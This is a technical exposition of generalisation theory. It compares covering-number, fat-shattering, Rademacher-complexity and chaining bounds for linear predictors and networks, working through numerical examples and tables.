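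No rescaling is necessary if the class limits Σⱼ |wⱼ| directly. *Learning finite-dimensional coding schemes with nonlinear reconstruction maps* (2018) applies the sampling argument to the weight vector by drawing signed coordinates with probabilities proportional to |wⱼ|. If Σⱼ |wⱼ| is at most M, this covers the weight vectors in Euclidean distance with metric entropy at most ⌈M²/ε²⌉ log(2p + 1). The same cover works on every input of norm at most 1, by the equality at the start of this section. With M = 10 and ε = 0.1 the figure is again 145,000. So the metric entropy in parameter space does not always include a factor of p either, at least at coarse scales. The full Euclidean ball has that factor because it extends equally far in all p directions, whereas the set with bounded Σⱼ |wⱼ| has far less volume.

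The factor log p is unavoidable for this second class. Its 2p corners, each with the whole weight M on one coordinate, are at least 1.4M apart, so any cover at a scale below 0.7M needs a separate representative for each.

### Removing the logarithm of p

For Euclidean norms, even log p can go. Only the part of w that lies in the span of the training inputs affects the outputs on the sample, and the span has at most n dimensions. Choose perpendicular axes within the span and describe the weights and inputs by their coordinates along those axes. No norm increases, and there are now at most n coordinates. Maurey's argument then gives

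log N ≤ ⌈B²/ε²⌉ · log(2n + 1),

or 117,000 for the running example at ε = 0.1. The number of parameters can even be infinite, as it is for some kernel methods, which apply a linear predictor to a very long or infinite list of features computed from the input.

The factor (B/ε)² is close to the best possible for a bound that must hold for every sample. Suppose the 60,000 inputs consist of 3,750 perpendicular unit vectors, each repeated 16 times. The output vectors then form a 3,750-dimensional ball whose radius in the sample norm is 10/√3,750, or 0.163. The lower volume limit at ε = 0.1 is 3,750 × log 1.63, or about 1,840, which is roughly 0.18(B/ε)². Other samples need far smaller covers. If all 60,000 inputs are perpendicular to one another, every predictor in the class has outputs of root-mean-square size at most 0.041, so the zero predictor alone covers the class at ε = 0.1. Such structure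 can reduce a count on the sample but not a count over all inputs.

### The largest difference on the sample

The root-mean-square distance allows a representative to be far off on a few examples, but some proofs need the representative to be within ε on every training input. Zhang's other method for bounding covering numbers borrows from online learning, where a standard analysis limits the number of mistakes a learner makes before its predictions settle. For Euclidean norms, a version of this argument takes only a few lines.

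Fix a target w and start from v = 0. If v and w differ by more than ε on some training input xᵢ, add εxᵢ to v or subtract it, whichever moves the output of v towards that of w. This changes the squared distance ‖w − v‖² by at most

−2ε|(w − v)·xᵢ| + ε²‖xᵢ‖²,

which is below −2ε² + ε² = −ε². The squared distance starts at no more than B² and cannot become negative, so the process stops after at most B²/ε² corrections. At that point v is within ε of w on every training input. The final v depends only on the list of corrections, each of which names one of n inputs and a sign. Allowing for lists that end early, there are at most (2n + 1)^(B²/ε²) possibilities. The metric entropy is therefore at most (B/ε)² log(2n + 1), just as for the root-mean-square distance, and p does not appear.

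Zhang's theorem for the largest difference covers the same family of norms as before, with larger constants:

log N ≤ 36(q − 1) · (a²b²/ε²) · log( 2⌈4ab/ε + 2⌉n + 1 ).

For the running example at ε = 1, this is about 56,000, compared with 1,200 from the Euclidean argument and at least 2.3 million for a cover over all inputs. At ε = 0.1, the constant 36 raises it to 6.4 million, so it is no improvement there. However, it would stay the same even if the class had a billion parameters.

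### Margin bounds before Rademacher complexity

Learning theorists proved bounds that depend on the size of the weights instead of their number before they routinely used Rademacher complexity. The early proofs used covers on the sample and a scale-sensitive version of the VC dimension.

The VC dimension asks how many inputs a class can label in every possible way. The fat-shattering dimension, which Attias and Kontorovich (2021), in *Fat-Shattering Dimension of k-fold Aggregations*, trace to Kearns and Schapire in 1994, also requires the labellings to be clear-cut. A class γ-shatters the inputs x₁, …, x_m if there are thresholds r₁, …, r_m such that, for every pattern of signs sᵢ = ±1, some f in the class satisfies

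sᵢ(f(xᵢ) − rᵢ) ≥ γ for every i.

The fat-shattering dimension at scale γ, written fat(γ), is the largest m for which this is possible.

For linear predictors, fat(γ) is at most (B/γ)². To see why, suppose the class γ-shatters m inputs, and let w_s be the weight vector that works for the pattern s. Add the m inequalities and average over all patterns. The thresholds cancel, because each sign is positive as often as it is negative, which leaves

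mγ ≤ average of w_s·(Σᵢ sᵢxᵢ) ≤ B · average of ‖Σᵢ sᵢxᵢ‖ ≤ B√m.

The last step holds because the cross terms in the squared norm also average to zero. Dividing by γ√m and squaring gives m ≤ (B/γ)². Perpendicular unit inputs reach this limit if it is at most p. In the running example, fat(1) is therefore 100, while the VC dimension of the corresponding classifiers is 1,000,000. The number of parameters is the tighter limit only when γ is below 0.01.

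Bartlett, in *For valid generalization, the size of the weights is more important*, turned this dimension into a bound on classification error. Call an example's margin y·f(x), which is positive when the sign of f(x) is correct and large when the prediction is also clear-cut. With probability at least 1 − ζ, every f in the class has a misclassification rate of at most

(fraction of training examples with margin below γ) + √( (2/n) · ( D log(50en/D) log₂(1250n) + log(4/ζ) ) ),

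where D = fat(γ/16). Bartlett credits Vapnik with the idea of using the size of the outputs in this way, at first only for linear classes. The margin is essential. For a learner that looks only at how many training examples it gets wrong, there are distributions for which the usual VC bound is the best possible up to logarithmic factors.

Bartlett's main application was to networks of sigmoid units, which pass a weighted sum through a fixed, bounded Lipschitz function. The class of two-layer networks with any number of hidden units and output weights whose absolute values sum to at most A has infinite VC dimension. Its fat-shattering dimension is at most of order A²d/γ², ignoring logarithms, where d is the number of input coordinates. If the hidden weights obey the same limit and every input coordinate is at most b in size, the bound becomes of order b²A⁶ log d/γ⁴. Neither bound depends on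 the number of hidden units, because Maurey's lemma applies again, this time to hidden units instead of input coordinates. An average of a few signed hidden units approximates the output of the whole network on the sample, however many units the network has. The full version, *The sample complexity of pattern classification with neural networks* (Bartlett, 1998), contrasted this with earlier results suggesting that the number of examples should grow at least linearly with the number of parameters.

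Alternatives to fat-shattering arguments soon appeared. In *Empirical Margin Distributions and Bounding the Generalization Error of Combined Classifiers*, Koltchinskii and Panchenko pointed to difficulties in extending these arguments to general cost functions of the margin. In *Rademacher Averages and Phase Transitions in Glivenko–Cantelli Classes*, Mendelson (2002) introduced a replacement for the fat-shattering dimension and linked it to the growth of Rademacher averages. He found that the behaviour changes when fat(γ) grows as 1/γ², which is the rate for linear predictors.

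In the running example at γ = 1, D is 160², or 25,600, and the square-root term in Bartlett's bound is about 11.3. This is vacuous and worse than the 8.0 from covering the parameter space at δ = 0.01, although it would not grow with p. Most of the looseness comes from converting the fat-shattering dimension, fat(γ), into a covering number, which introduces the factor of 16 and two logarithms.

A lemma inside Bartlett's proof uses the covering number directly. The cover now depends on the inputs, so nobody can draw up the list of representatives before seeing the data, as the union bound in the previous section required. Bartlett therefore compares the training sample with an imaginary second sample of n fresh examples and covers the class on all 2n inputs together. Once these inputs are fixed, the list is fixed too, and the only remaining randomness is which examples went into which sample.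 Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound then apply to that random split. The representatives must be within γ/2 on every input, so that an example with margin γ under f still has margin at least γ/2 under the representative. The square-root term becomes

√( (2/n) · ( log N + log(2/ζ) ) ),

where N is the size of a cover at scale γ/2 in the largest difference on the 2n inputs.

For γ = 1, the correction argument needs at most 400 corrections, each with 2 × 120,000 + 1 options, so log N is at most about 4,960. With ζ = 0.01, the square-root term is 0.41. Therefore, with 99 per cent probability, a predictor from the running example that has margin at least 1 on every training example misclassifies at most 41 per cent of new examples. This bound comes entirely from counting a cover and would be the same if the predictor had a billion parameters.

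## Measuring how well a class fits random signs

Like Bartlett's proof, Rademacher complexity uses a random split of the examples into two parts, but it doesn't require a cover. It measures the largest difference between the two parts that any model in the whole class can show.

### The definition and its extremes

Let σ₁, …, σₙ be independent random signs, each +1 or −1 with probability 1/2. For a class G of real-valued functions and a fixed sample z₁, …, zₙ, the empirical Rademacher complexity is

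R̂(G) = E [ sup over g in G of (1/n) Σᵢ σᵢ g(zᵢ) ].

The average runs over the signs only, and sup means the largest value, or the limit if no function attains it. Averaging R̂(G) over samples as well gives the expected Rademacher complexity R(G). (R no longer stands for the radius of a ball.)

The sup is taken inside the average over signs, so the best function is chosen separately for each draw. Lu and Liu (2025), in *Rademacher complexity*, point out that taking the sup outside the average would give 0 for every class, because the average of σᵢg(zᵢ) is 0 for any fixed g. For the same reason, a class with only one function has complexity 0.

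At the other extreme, suppose the functions take the values ±1 and realise every sign pattern on the sample. For any draw, some function matches all n signs, so the sup is always 1 and R̂ = 1. Other classes fall in between. If G contains only the constants +1 and −1, the sup is |Σσᵢ|/n, which averages about √(2/(πn)), or 0.0033 for n = 60,000. For the 1,024 coin-tossing classifiers on ten examples, the complexity averages about 0.93.

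Random signs are relevant because they behave like labels that contain nothing to learn. Suppose the labels yᵢ = ±1 are fair coin tosses. Every classifier f then has an expected error of 1/2, and its gap is

1/2 − (1/n) Σᵢ (1 − yᵢf(xᵢ))/2 = (1/2) · (1/n) Σᵢ yᵢf(xᵢ),

or half its correlation with the labels. The expected value of the largest gap in the class F is therefore exactly R(F)/2. For the coin-tossing classifiers this is 0.46. With ordinary labels the equality becomes a pair of inequalities.

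Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund (2024) give a second interpretation of R̂ in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory*. They treat the examples with sign +1 as one fictitious data set and those with sign −1 as another, so R̂ measures how differently a single model can score on the two.

Probabilists had long used random signs inside proofs. Koltchinskii (2001), in *Rademacher Penalties and Structural Risk Minimization*, proposed computing a class's Rademacher complexity from the training data and using it as a penalty when choosing between classes. He noted that the usual penalties based on VC dimension are conservative upper bounds on this complexity. Bartlett and Mendelson (2002), in *Rademacher and Gaussian Complexities*, proved general risk bounds and gave rules for finding the complexity of a large class from that of its parts. One rule is that a class has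 the same complexity as the set of all weighted averages of its members, however many are averaged.

### From random signs to the gap

Let G now be the loss class, which contains the function z = (x, y) ↦ ℓ(f(x), y) for each f in F. All its values lie in [0,1]. Write Φ for the largest gap in the class on the sample:

Φ = sup over g in G of ( E g − (1/n) Σᵢ g(zᵢ) ).

The proof begins by showing that Φ is rarely far above its mean. McDiarmid's inequality extends Hoeffding's from averages to any quantity that depends only slightly on each of n independent inputs. If replacing one input changes the quantity by at most c, it exceeds its mean by more than t with probability at most exp(−2t²/(nc²)). Replacing one example changes every training average by at most 1/n, so it changes Φ by at most 1/n. With probability at least 1 − ζ,

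Φ ≤ E Φ + √( log(1/ζ) / (2n) ).

The second term is the bound for one model fixed in advance. The size of the class affects only E Φ.

To bound E Φ, imagine a second sample z′₁, …, z′ₙ from the same distribution. Its average loss has mean E g, so we can replace E g with that average and move the expectation outside the sup. This can only increase the result, because a maximum of averages is never larger than the average of the maxima:

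E Φ ≤ E sup over g of (1/n) Σᵢ ( g(z′ᵢ) − g(zᵢ) ).

Next comes symmetrisation. Exchanging zᵢ and z′ᵢ reverses the sign of the i-th term but leaves the distribution unchanged, since the two examples are independent draws from the same source. We can therefore multiply each term by a random sign σᵢ without changing the expectation. Taking the sup separately over the two halves of the difference gives two equal quantities:

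E Φ ≤ E sup (1/n) Σᵢ σᵢ g(z′ᵢ) + E sup (1/n) Σᵢ (−σᵢ) g(zᵢ) = 2R(G).

The last step replaces R with R̂, which depends only on the sample in hand. One new example changes R̂ by at most 1/n, so McDiarmid's inequality applies again. Allowing a failure probability of ζ/2 for each use, we pay the confidence term once for Φ and twice for 2R. With probability at least 1 − ζ, every f in F satisfies

gap(f) ≤ 2R̂(G) + 3 √( log(2/ζ) / (2n) ).

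For n = 60,000 and ζ = 0.01, the last term is 0.020. An upper bound on R̂ that holds for every possible sample also holds for R, as *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (2026) notes for covering and norm estimates. With such a bound, we can skip the last step, and the confidence term is 0.0062.

Calculating R̂ exactly requires finding the best function for each of the 2ⁿ sign patterns. Bartlett and Mendelson show that a single random draw of signs is usually enough: for functions with values in [−1,1] and n = 60,000, it estimates the expected complexity to within 0.013 with 99 per cent probability. But even one draw requires optimising over the whole class, which is hard for many interesting classes, so most applications use a bound on R̂ derived by hand.

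### The matching lower bound

A similar argument works in reverse, under the name of desymmetrisation. Put absolute values inside the definition of R, and let Δ be the expected value of the largest absolute difference |E g − (1/n) Σᵢ g(zᵢ)| over the class. Subtracting and adding E g gives

R(G) ≤ E sup |(1/n) Σᵢ σᵢ ( g(zᵢ) − E g )| + E |(1/n) Σᵢ σᵢ|.

The final term is at most 1/√n. In the other one, replace E g with the average over a second sample, then remove the signs by the same exchange of zᵢ and z′ᵢ. What remains is the largest difference between two sample averages. Each average differs from E g by Δ in expectation at worst, so this term is at most 2Δ. Combining this with the upper bound,

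R(G)/2 − 1/(2√n) ≤ Δ ≤ 2R(G).

Awasthi, Frank and Mohri state the result in this form in *On the Rademacher Complexity of Linear Hypothesis Sets* (2020). For R = 0.1 and n = 60,000, Δ lies between 0.048 and 0.2. Rademacher complexity thus measures uniform convergence to within a factor of about 2 in either direction. Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin conclude in their survey *Deep learning* (2021) that R tends to 0 if and only if the largest gap in the class does.

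*The Modern Mathematics of Deep Learning* (2021) also includes the absolute values but notes that many proofs are easier without them. The two versions are equal for any class that contains −g whenever it contains g. Bartlett and Mendelson also multiply by 2, so comparing constants from different papers requires checking which definition each one uses.

The lower bound concerns only the worst model in the class. The survey *Deep learning* points out that R is at least of order 1/√n as soon as some model's loss varies from example to example. Yet the error of a good learner can fall faster. For the squared loss and predictions in [−1,1], the survey bounds the expected loss of any model that fits the training data perfectly by a constant times

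(log n)⁴ R̄² + log(1/ζ)/n,

where R̄ is the largest value of R̂ over all samples. If R̄ is of order 1/√n, this is nearly 1/n. However, (log n)⁴ is already about 14,600 at n = 60,000, so the formula is of little use except for very large samples.

### The linear case, line by line

For linear predictors with weight norm at most B, we can calculate the sup directly:

R̂(F) = (1/n) E sup over ‖w‖ ≤ B of Σᵢ σᵢ w·xᵢ

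= (1/n) E sup over ‖w‖ ≤ B of w·(Σᵢ σᵢxᵢ)

= (B/n) E ‖Σᵢ σᵢxᵢ‖

≤ (B/n) ( E ‖Σᵢ σᵢxᵢ‖² )^(1/2)

= (B/n) ( Σᵢ ‖xᵢ‖² + Σ_{i≠j} E[σᵢσⱼ] xᵢ·xⱼ )^(1/2)

= (B/n) ( Σᵢ ‖xᵢ‖² )^(1/2)

≤ B · max ‖xᵢ‖ / √n.

The second line takes w outside the sum. The third holds because the best w has length B and points in the direction of the signed sum. The fourth follows because the mean of a quantity is at most the square root of its mean square. The cross terms then average to zero, because σᵢσⱼ is +1 or −1 with equal probability when i and j differ.

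The number of parameters p does not appear at any step. The supremum over a million-dimensional ball reduces to the length of one vector, and that length depends on how the inputs add up with random signs. Bartlett and Mendelson do the same calculation for kernel methods.

For the running example, R̂ is at most 10/√60,000, or 0.041. Awasthi and colleagues prove a lower bound that is smaller by a factor of only √2, so if every input has norm 1, R̂ is at least 0.029 on any sample.

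When the inputs are perpendicular, the predictors can match any pattern of signs, but only with very small outputs, so R̂ is small. Suppose the sample consists of 60,000 perpendicular unit vectors, which is possible with a million coordinates. For any signs σᵢ, the vector w = (10/√n) Σᵢ σᵢxᵢ has norm 10 and its output on xᵢ is 0.041σᵢ, so it gets every sign right. The predictors therefore have R̂ = 0.041 on this sample, while the classifiers that output only the sign of w·x have R̂ = 1.

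### Contraction, and the bound for the running example

The generalisation bound needs the complexity of the loss class, whereas the calculation above is for the predictors. Contraction connects the two. If the loss is L-Lipschitz in the prediction, then

R̂(ℓ∘F) ≤ L · R̂(F),

where ℓ∘F is the loss class. Bartlett and Mendelson credit the inequality to Ledoux and Talagrand. Their own version has an extra factor of 2 because of the absolute values.

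The proof replaces the loss on one example at a time. Fix all the signs except σ₁, and let A(f) be the contribution of the other examples to the sum. Let φ be the loss on the first example as a function of the prediction. Averaging over σ₁ = ±1 gives half of

sup over f and f′ of [ A(f) + A(f′) + φ(f(x₁)) − φ(f′(x₁)) ].

The difference of losses is at most L|f(x₁) − f′(x₁)|. Exchanging f and f′ does not change A(f) + A(f′), so we may assume that f has the larger output and drop the absolute value. The result is the original expression with L·f(x₁) in place of φ(f(x₁)). Repeating this for all n examples proves the inequality. Since the argument treats each example separately, φ can depend on the label.

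With L = 1, the running example's loss class has complexity at most 0.041. The gap is therefore at most

2 × 0.0408 + 0.0199 = 0.10

with 99 per cent probability, or 0.088 with the smaller confidence term. Covering the parameter space gave 8.0 at δ = 0.01 and about 6.5 at best. A predictor from this class with margin at least 1 on every training example misclassifies at most 10 per cent of new examples, compared with the 41 per cent that came from a cover on the sample. The bound falls below 1 at about 620 examples, whereas the parameter-space bound needed about 3.7 million.

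The 0–1 loss jumps at zero and is therefore not Lipschitz, so the bound needs a margin γ and a ramp loss that is 1/γ-Lipschitz. The misclassification rate is then at most the fraction of training examples with margin below γ, plus 2R̂(F)/γ and the confidence term. In the running example, the bound is vacuous for any γ below about 0.083. The margin must be fixed before seeing the data, but Kakade, Sridharan and Tewari, in *On the Complexity of Linear Prediction*, prove a version that holds for all margins at once, with 4 in place of 2 and a small extra term. At γ = 1, their version raises the bound from 0.10 to about 0.17.

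### The choice of norm

The linear calculation used Euclidean norms for both the weights and the inputs. Other limits on the weights change the maximum over w, and the result can then depend on the dimension.

Suppose the absolute values of the weights sum to at most B, a limit known as an ℓ1 bound, and every input coordinate lies in [−1,1]. Let vⱼ = Σᵢ σᵢxᵢⱼ, where xᵢⱼ is coordinate j of the i-th input. The best w puts all its weight on the coordinate where |vⱼ| is largest, so

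R̂(F) = (B/n) E maxⱼ |vⱼ|.

This is the expected maximum of the 2p quantities ±vⱼ. For any t > 0,

exp(t · E maxⱼ |vⱼ|) ≤ E exp(t · maxⱼ |vⱼ|) ≤ Σⱼ ( E exp(tvⱼ) + E exp(−tvⱼ) ) ≤ 2p · exp(nt²/2).

The middle step bounds a maximum of positive numbers by their sum, which is where p comes in. The last step uses the fact that vⱼ is a sum of n independent terms of size at most 1. Taking logarithms, dividing by t and choosing the best t gives

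R̂(F) ≤ B √( 2 log(2p) / n ).

With B = 10 and a million parameters, R̂ is at most 0.22 and the bound on the gap is 0.46. A thousand times as many parameters would raise the bound only to 0.55. Kakade and colleagues reach the same n^(−1/2) rate by a different proof, and observe that the covering technique previously used for this class would give n^(−1/4).

The logarithm is necessary in general. Awasthi and colleagues construct a data set with p = 2ⁿ features in which each feature takes a different pattern of ±1 values across the sample. One feature always matches the random signs exactly, so R̂ = B. They acknowledge that having so many features is unrealistic in most applications. The logarithm also depends on the weak condition on the inputs, which allows their Euclidean norm to be as large as √p. If the inputs have Euclidean norm at most 1, as in the running example, the ℓ1-bounded class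 is part of the Euclidean ball and R̂ is again at most 0.041.

Now suppose that each weight only has to satisfy |wⱼ| ≤ B separately. The best w then gains from every coordinate at once, by giving wⱼ the sign of vⱼ:

R̂(F) = (B/n) Σⱼ E |vⱼ| ≤ Bp/√n.

Awasthi and colleagues prove a lower bound of Bp/√(2n) for features equal to ±1, so the factor of p is unavoidable. One factor of √p comes from the weights, since a vector of p entries of size B has Euclidean norm B√p. The other comes from the inputs, whose norm is √p when each coordinate has size 1. Awasthi and colleagues knew of no earlier bound for this kind of limit on the weights.

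The following table gives upper bounds on R̂ for n = 60,000. For a 1-Lipschitz loss, the bound on the generalisation gap is informative only when the bound on R̂ is below about 0.49.

| Limit on the weights | Limit on the inputs | Bound on R̂ | p = 1,000 | p = 1,000,000 | p = 1,000,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean norm ≤ 10 | Euclidean norm ≤ 1 | 10/√n | 0.041 | 0.041 | 0.041 |
| Sum of absolute values ≤ 10 | Each coordinate in [−1,1] | 10√(2 log(2p)/n) | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.27 |
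| Euclidean norm ≤ 10 | Each coordinate in [−1,1] | 10√(p/n) | 1.3 | 41 | 1,290 |
| Each weight in [−10,10] | Each coordinate in [−1,1] | 10p/√n | 41 | 40,800 | 40,800,000 |

### The scale of the features

The third row of the table is a common case, because practitioners often rescale every feature to have variance 1. A typical input then has norm about √d. With a million features, the norm is about 1,000, and the running example's bound rises from 0.10 to about 80.

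This Rademacher bound is larger than the bound from covering the parameters, though both are vacuous. It is proportional to the norm of the inputs, while the covering bound depends on their scale only through a logarithm and so rises only from 8.0 to 11.0.

If the features are independent Gaussians, a better proof of uniform convergence would not help. The 60,000 inputs are then linearly independent, and weights of norm about √(n/(d − n)), or 0.25, reproduce any ±1 labels exactly. The class with weight norm 10 can therefore produce any pattern of 0 and 1 ramp losses on the sample. The best fit to each draw of signs has a loss of 1 wherever σᵢ = +1 and 0 elsewhere, so the loss class has a complexity of 1/2. The bound includes twice this complexity, which is 1, so it is vacuous even without contraction. Desymmetrisation gives a lower bound of 0.248 on the expected largest gap.

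Dividing every feature by 1,000 does not change the bound. The weights would have to be 1,000 times larger to make the same predictions, and the bound depends only on the product of the feature norm and the weight norm.

What matters is the total variance of the features. For features with mean zero, averaging the linear calculation over samples gives

R(F) ≤ B √( E‖x‖² / n ),

and E‖x‖² is the sum of the p variances. If they are all 1, the sum is p. If the j-th feature has variance 1/j², the sum stays below 1.65 for any number of features, and the bound on the gap is about 0.11 in the running example. With variances of 1/j, a million features have a total variance of 14.4, and the bound is about 0.32. A million features may therefore contribute very little, provided that most of them hardly vary.

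### The norm needed to fit the data

So far B has been fixed at 10. If fitting the training data requires larger weights as n grows, the bound B/√n may not shrink. For example, to fit ±1 labels on n perpendicular unit inputs, the weights must have norm at least √n. With B = √n, the bound on R̂ is 1 for every sample size.

Noise in the labels forces such growth whenever the learner fits them perfectly. Suppose that, in the running example, chance reverses 10 per cent of the labels independently of the inputs. Every predictor then has an expected ramp loss of at least 0.1, so one with zero training loss has a gap of at least 0.1. But with 99 per cent probability, the gap of every predictor with norm at most B is below 2B/√n + 0.0062. Any perfect fit must therefore have

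B ≥ (√n/2)(0.1 − 0.0062),

which is about 11.5 for n = 60,000. With 6 million examples, the same reasoning requires a norm of about 122. A norm limit large enough to allow a perfect fit thus keeps the bound at 0.1 or more, however much data the learner has.

*Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (2026) proves a related result for regression, using norms that measure both a function's size and its derivatives. When the input dimension is fixed, any function that fits noisy data exactly with close to the smallest possible norm has an error that does not shrink to zero as n tends to infinity. Choosing the smallest norm is therefore not enough for good generalisation, and the paper suggests that large samples may require stopping short of a perfect fit.

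## How covers at many scales bound Rademacher complexity

For linear predictors, the supremum reduced to the length of a single vector, but few classes allow such a direct calculation. For most others, we have to bound the supremum with a cover. After symmetrisation, only the signs are random, so the cover can use the sample distance and its representatives can depend on the training inputs.

### One cover

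Massart's finite-class lemma bounds the Rademacher complexity of a finite list. If every function in G has sample norm at most r, then

R̂(G) ≤ r √( 2 log|G| / n ).

The proof is the same as for ℓ1-bounded weights in the previous section, with |G| in place of 2p and nr² in place of n. For the 1,024 coin-tossing classifiers on ten examples, the lemma gives a bound of 1.18, while the actual complexity is about 0.93.

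Now let the class be infinite, and let N(ε) be the size of its smallest ε-cover in the sample distance. Replace each f with its nearest representative f′. The correlation of f − f′ with any signs is at most the mean absolute difference between the two functions, which is at most ε. Massart's lemma handles the representatives, so

R̂ ≤ ε + r √( 2 log N(ε) / n ).

Rebeschini proves this with covers in the mean absolute difference, which can be smaller.

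In the running example it is best to apply the bound to the losses. The loss is 1-Lipschitz, so an ε-cover of the predictors is also an ε-cover of the losses, and r is 1 instead of 10. Maurey's argument gives log N(ε) ≤ (B/ε)²Λ, ignoring the rounding up, where Λ = log(2m + 1) and m is the smaller of n and p. The bound becomes

R̂ ≤ ε + (B/ε) √(2Λ/n).

A smaller ε reduces the first term and increases the second. They balance at ε = √B · (2Λ/n)^(1/4), so the bound shrinks only as n^(−1/4). At n = 60,000, the best ε is 0.44 and the bound on the gap is 1.8.

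### Many covers

The single-cover bound is loose because a fine cover has many representatives that lie close together. Massart's lemma multiplies the square root of the log of their number by r, the size of the largest function, even though neighbouring representatives differ by much less than r. Chaining instead applies the lemma to these differences.

Let εⱼ = r/2ʲ, and choose a smallest cover at each of the scales ε₁, …, ε_m. Let fⱼ be the representative of f at scale εⱼ, and let f₀ = 0. Then

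f = (f₁ − f₀) + (f₂ − f₁) + … + (f_m − f_{m−1}) + (f − f_m).

Both fⱼ and fⱼ₋₁ are close to f, so the link fⱼ − fⱼ₋₁ has sample norm at most εⱼ + εⱼ₋₁ = 3εⱼ. There are at most N(εⱼ)·N(εⱼ₋₁) ≤ N(εⱼ)² possible links at step j. By Massart's lemma, their complexity is at most

3εⱼ √( 4 log N(εⱼ) / n ) = 6εⱼ √( log N(εⱼ) / n ).

Since εⱼ = 2(εⱼ − εⱼ₊₁), this equals 12/√n times the area of a rectangle of width εⱼ − εⱼ₊₁ and height √log N(εⱼ). Covering numbers grow as the scale shrinks, so the rectangle fits under the curve √log N(ε). The rectangles for different j do not overlap, and their total area is at most an integral. The final remainder f − f_m contributes at most ε_m. Stopping at a scale between 2α and 4α gives

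R̂ ≤ 4α + (12/√n) ∫ √log N(ε) dε, with ε running from α to r/2,

for any α up to r/2.

With α = 0 this is Dudley's integral, named after Richard Dudley, who later credited V. N. Sudakov with the first statement and proof. The version that stops at α appears in Srebro and Sridharan's *Note on Refined Dudley Integral Covering Number Bound*. *Testing the Manifold Hypothesis* (2013) credits them with stating it first, though in their own later work they trace the refinement to Mendelson. When the integral down to zero is infinite, α must be positive for the bound to be useful.

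For the linear class, √log N(ε) is at most B√Λ/ε, whose integral is a logarithm. The best α is 3B√(Λ/n), and

R̂ ≤ 12B √(Λ/n) · ( 1 + log( √n / (6B√Λ) ) ).

Apart from the factor √Λ, the rate is now n^(−1/2) log n. The logarithm arises because halving the scale doubles √log N(ε), so every scale contributes the same amount, 6B√(Λ/n), and the number of scales grows with log n. The direct calculation gave B/√n with no logarithm.

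### A better rate and a worse number

The table compares the four bounds for the running example at 99 per cent confidence, each with its best choice of scale. The rates omit factors of log p.

| Method | Rate in n | Bound on the gap at n = 60,000 | Examples for a gap of 0.1 | The same with p = 10⁹ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cover of the parameters | √(p log n / n) | 6.5 | 5 × 10⁸ | 5 × 10¹¹ |
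| One cover on the sample | n^(−1/4) | 1.8 | 7.4 × 10⁹ | 1.1 × 10¹⁰ |
| Chaining on the sample | n^(−1/2) log n | 4.0 | 3.6 × 10⁹ | 5.3 × 10⁹ |
| Direct calculation | n^(−1/2) | 0.10 | 6.2 × 10⁴ | 6.2 × 10⁴ |

The chaining bound shrinks faster than the bound from a single sample cover as the number of examples n grows, but its constant is much larger. At 60,000 examples, the chaining bound is more than twice as large. With a million parameters and at least as many examples, the single cover bounds R̂ by about 15 n^(−1/4), and chaining bounds it by 457/√n times a logarithmic factor. The chaining bound becomes the smaller one only beyond about 1.25 billion examples, where both limit the generalisation gap to 0.16.

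Constants also explain why the parameter cover does better than both sample covers at p = 10⁶. For a cover of size N, the counting term in the parameter bound is √(log N/(2n)). The single-cover Rademacher bound on the gap has 2√(2 log N/n), which is four times larger and so requires 16 times as many examples. Symmetrisation accounts for one factor of 2. The other comes from Massart's lemma, which uses the largest loss, 1, whereas Hoeffding's inequality uses half the range, 1/2. Subtracting 1/2 from every loss removes this second factor without changing R̂, and reduces the number of examples required from 7.4 billion to 1.9 billion.

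The sample covers are better when p is larger. A thousandfold increase in p multiplies the requirement for the parameter cover by a thousand, but raises the other two requirements by less than 50%.

Chaining can also use different counts at different scales. The volume count is smaller than Maurey's at the finest scales, and switching to it there makes the integral finite down to zero and reduces the number of examples chaining requires to 1.8 billion. This is still about 29,000 times the number required by the direct calculation.

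Bartlett's margin argument, which also uses a single cover on the sample, needs far fewer examples. Its representatives need only be within half the margin, so the scale does not shrink as the target gets stricter. For predictors with margin at least 1 on every training example, it guarantees an error of at most 10 per cent from about 1.2 million examples.

### Chaining over volume counts

Suppose the metric entropy comes from counting volumes in p dimensions, so that log N(ε) ≤ p log(1 + 2B/ε). With one cover at scale 1/√n, the bound on R̂ is of order √(p log n / n). Chaining removes the logarithm of n, because the integral converges:

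(12/√n) ∫ √( p log(1 + 2B/ε) ) dε = 12 √(p/n) ∫ √log(1 + 2B/ε) dε.

For B = 10 and ε between 0 and 1/2, the last integral is 1.08, so R̂ is at most 13√(p/n). The metric entropy is proportional to p at every scale, so √p factors out of the integral and combining scales cannot remove it.

Chaining improves on the rate √(p log n / n), but it doesn't give a smaller bound at realistic sample sizes. With 100 parameters and 60,000 examples, chaining bounds the gap by 1.08, which is vacuous, while a single parameter cover with Hoeffding's inequality gave 0.10. With these constants, chaining would give the smaller bound only if the number of examples had more than a thousand digits.

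The same thing happens for classifiers of VC dimension V. Counting labellings and applying Massart's lemma gives √(2V log(en/V)/n). Rebeschini removes the logarithm by bounding the covering number in the mean absolute difference by

( (10/ε) log(2e/ε) )^V,

with ε² in place of ε for the root-mean-square distance. This count does not grow with n, so chaining gives a constant times √(V/n).

### How the rate depends on the size of the covers

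Many classes are too large for a volume count, and their metric entropy grows as a power of 1/ε. Suppose log N(ε) is of order ε^(−q). A cover at a single scale gives a bound of order ε + n^(−1/2) ε^(−q/2), which is smallest when ε is of order n^(−1/(q+2)). Chaining integrates ε^(−q/2) over scales, and the resulting bound has three cases, depending on q.

- If q < 2, the integral converges at zero and R̂ is of order n^(−1/2).
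- If q = 2, as for the linear class, it diverges logarithmically, and stopping at α = n^(−1/2) gives n^(−1/2) log n.
- If q > 2, the finest scales dominate. The best α is of order n^(−1/q), and so is the bound.

| Metric entropy | One cover | Chaining |
|---|---|---|
| p log(1/ε) | √(p log n / n) | √(p/n) |
| ε^(−1) | n^(−1/3) | n^(−1/2) |
| ε^(−2) | n^(−1/4) | n^(−1/2) log n |
| ε^(−4) | n^(−1/6) | n^(−1/4) |
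| ε^(−10) | n^(−1/12) | n^(−1/10) |

With an entropy of ε^(−10), halving the bound takes about a thousand times as much data even after chaining.

### Sudakov's lower bound

Large covers on the sample also force Rademacher complexity to be large, up to a logarithmic factor. The cleanest version concerns the Gaussian complexity Ĝ, which has independent standard normal variables gᵢ in place of the signs. Sudakov's inequality concerns a class with M functions at sample distance at least ε from one another. For some constant c > 0,

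Ĝ ≥ c ε √( log M / n ).

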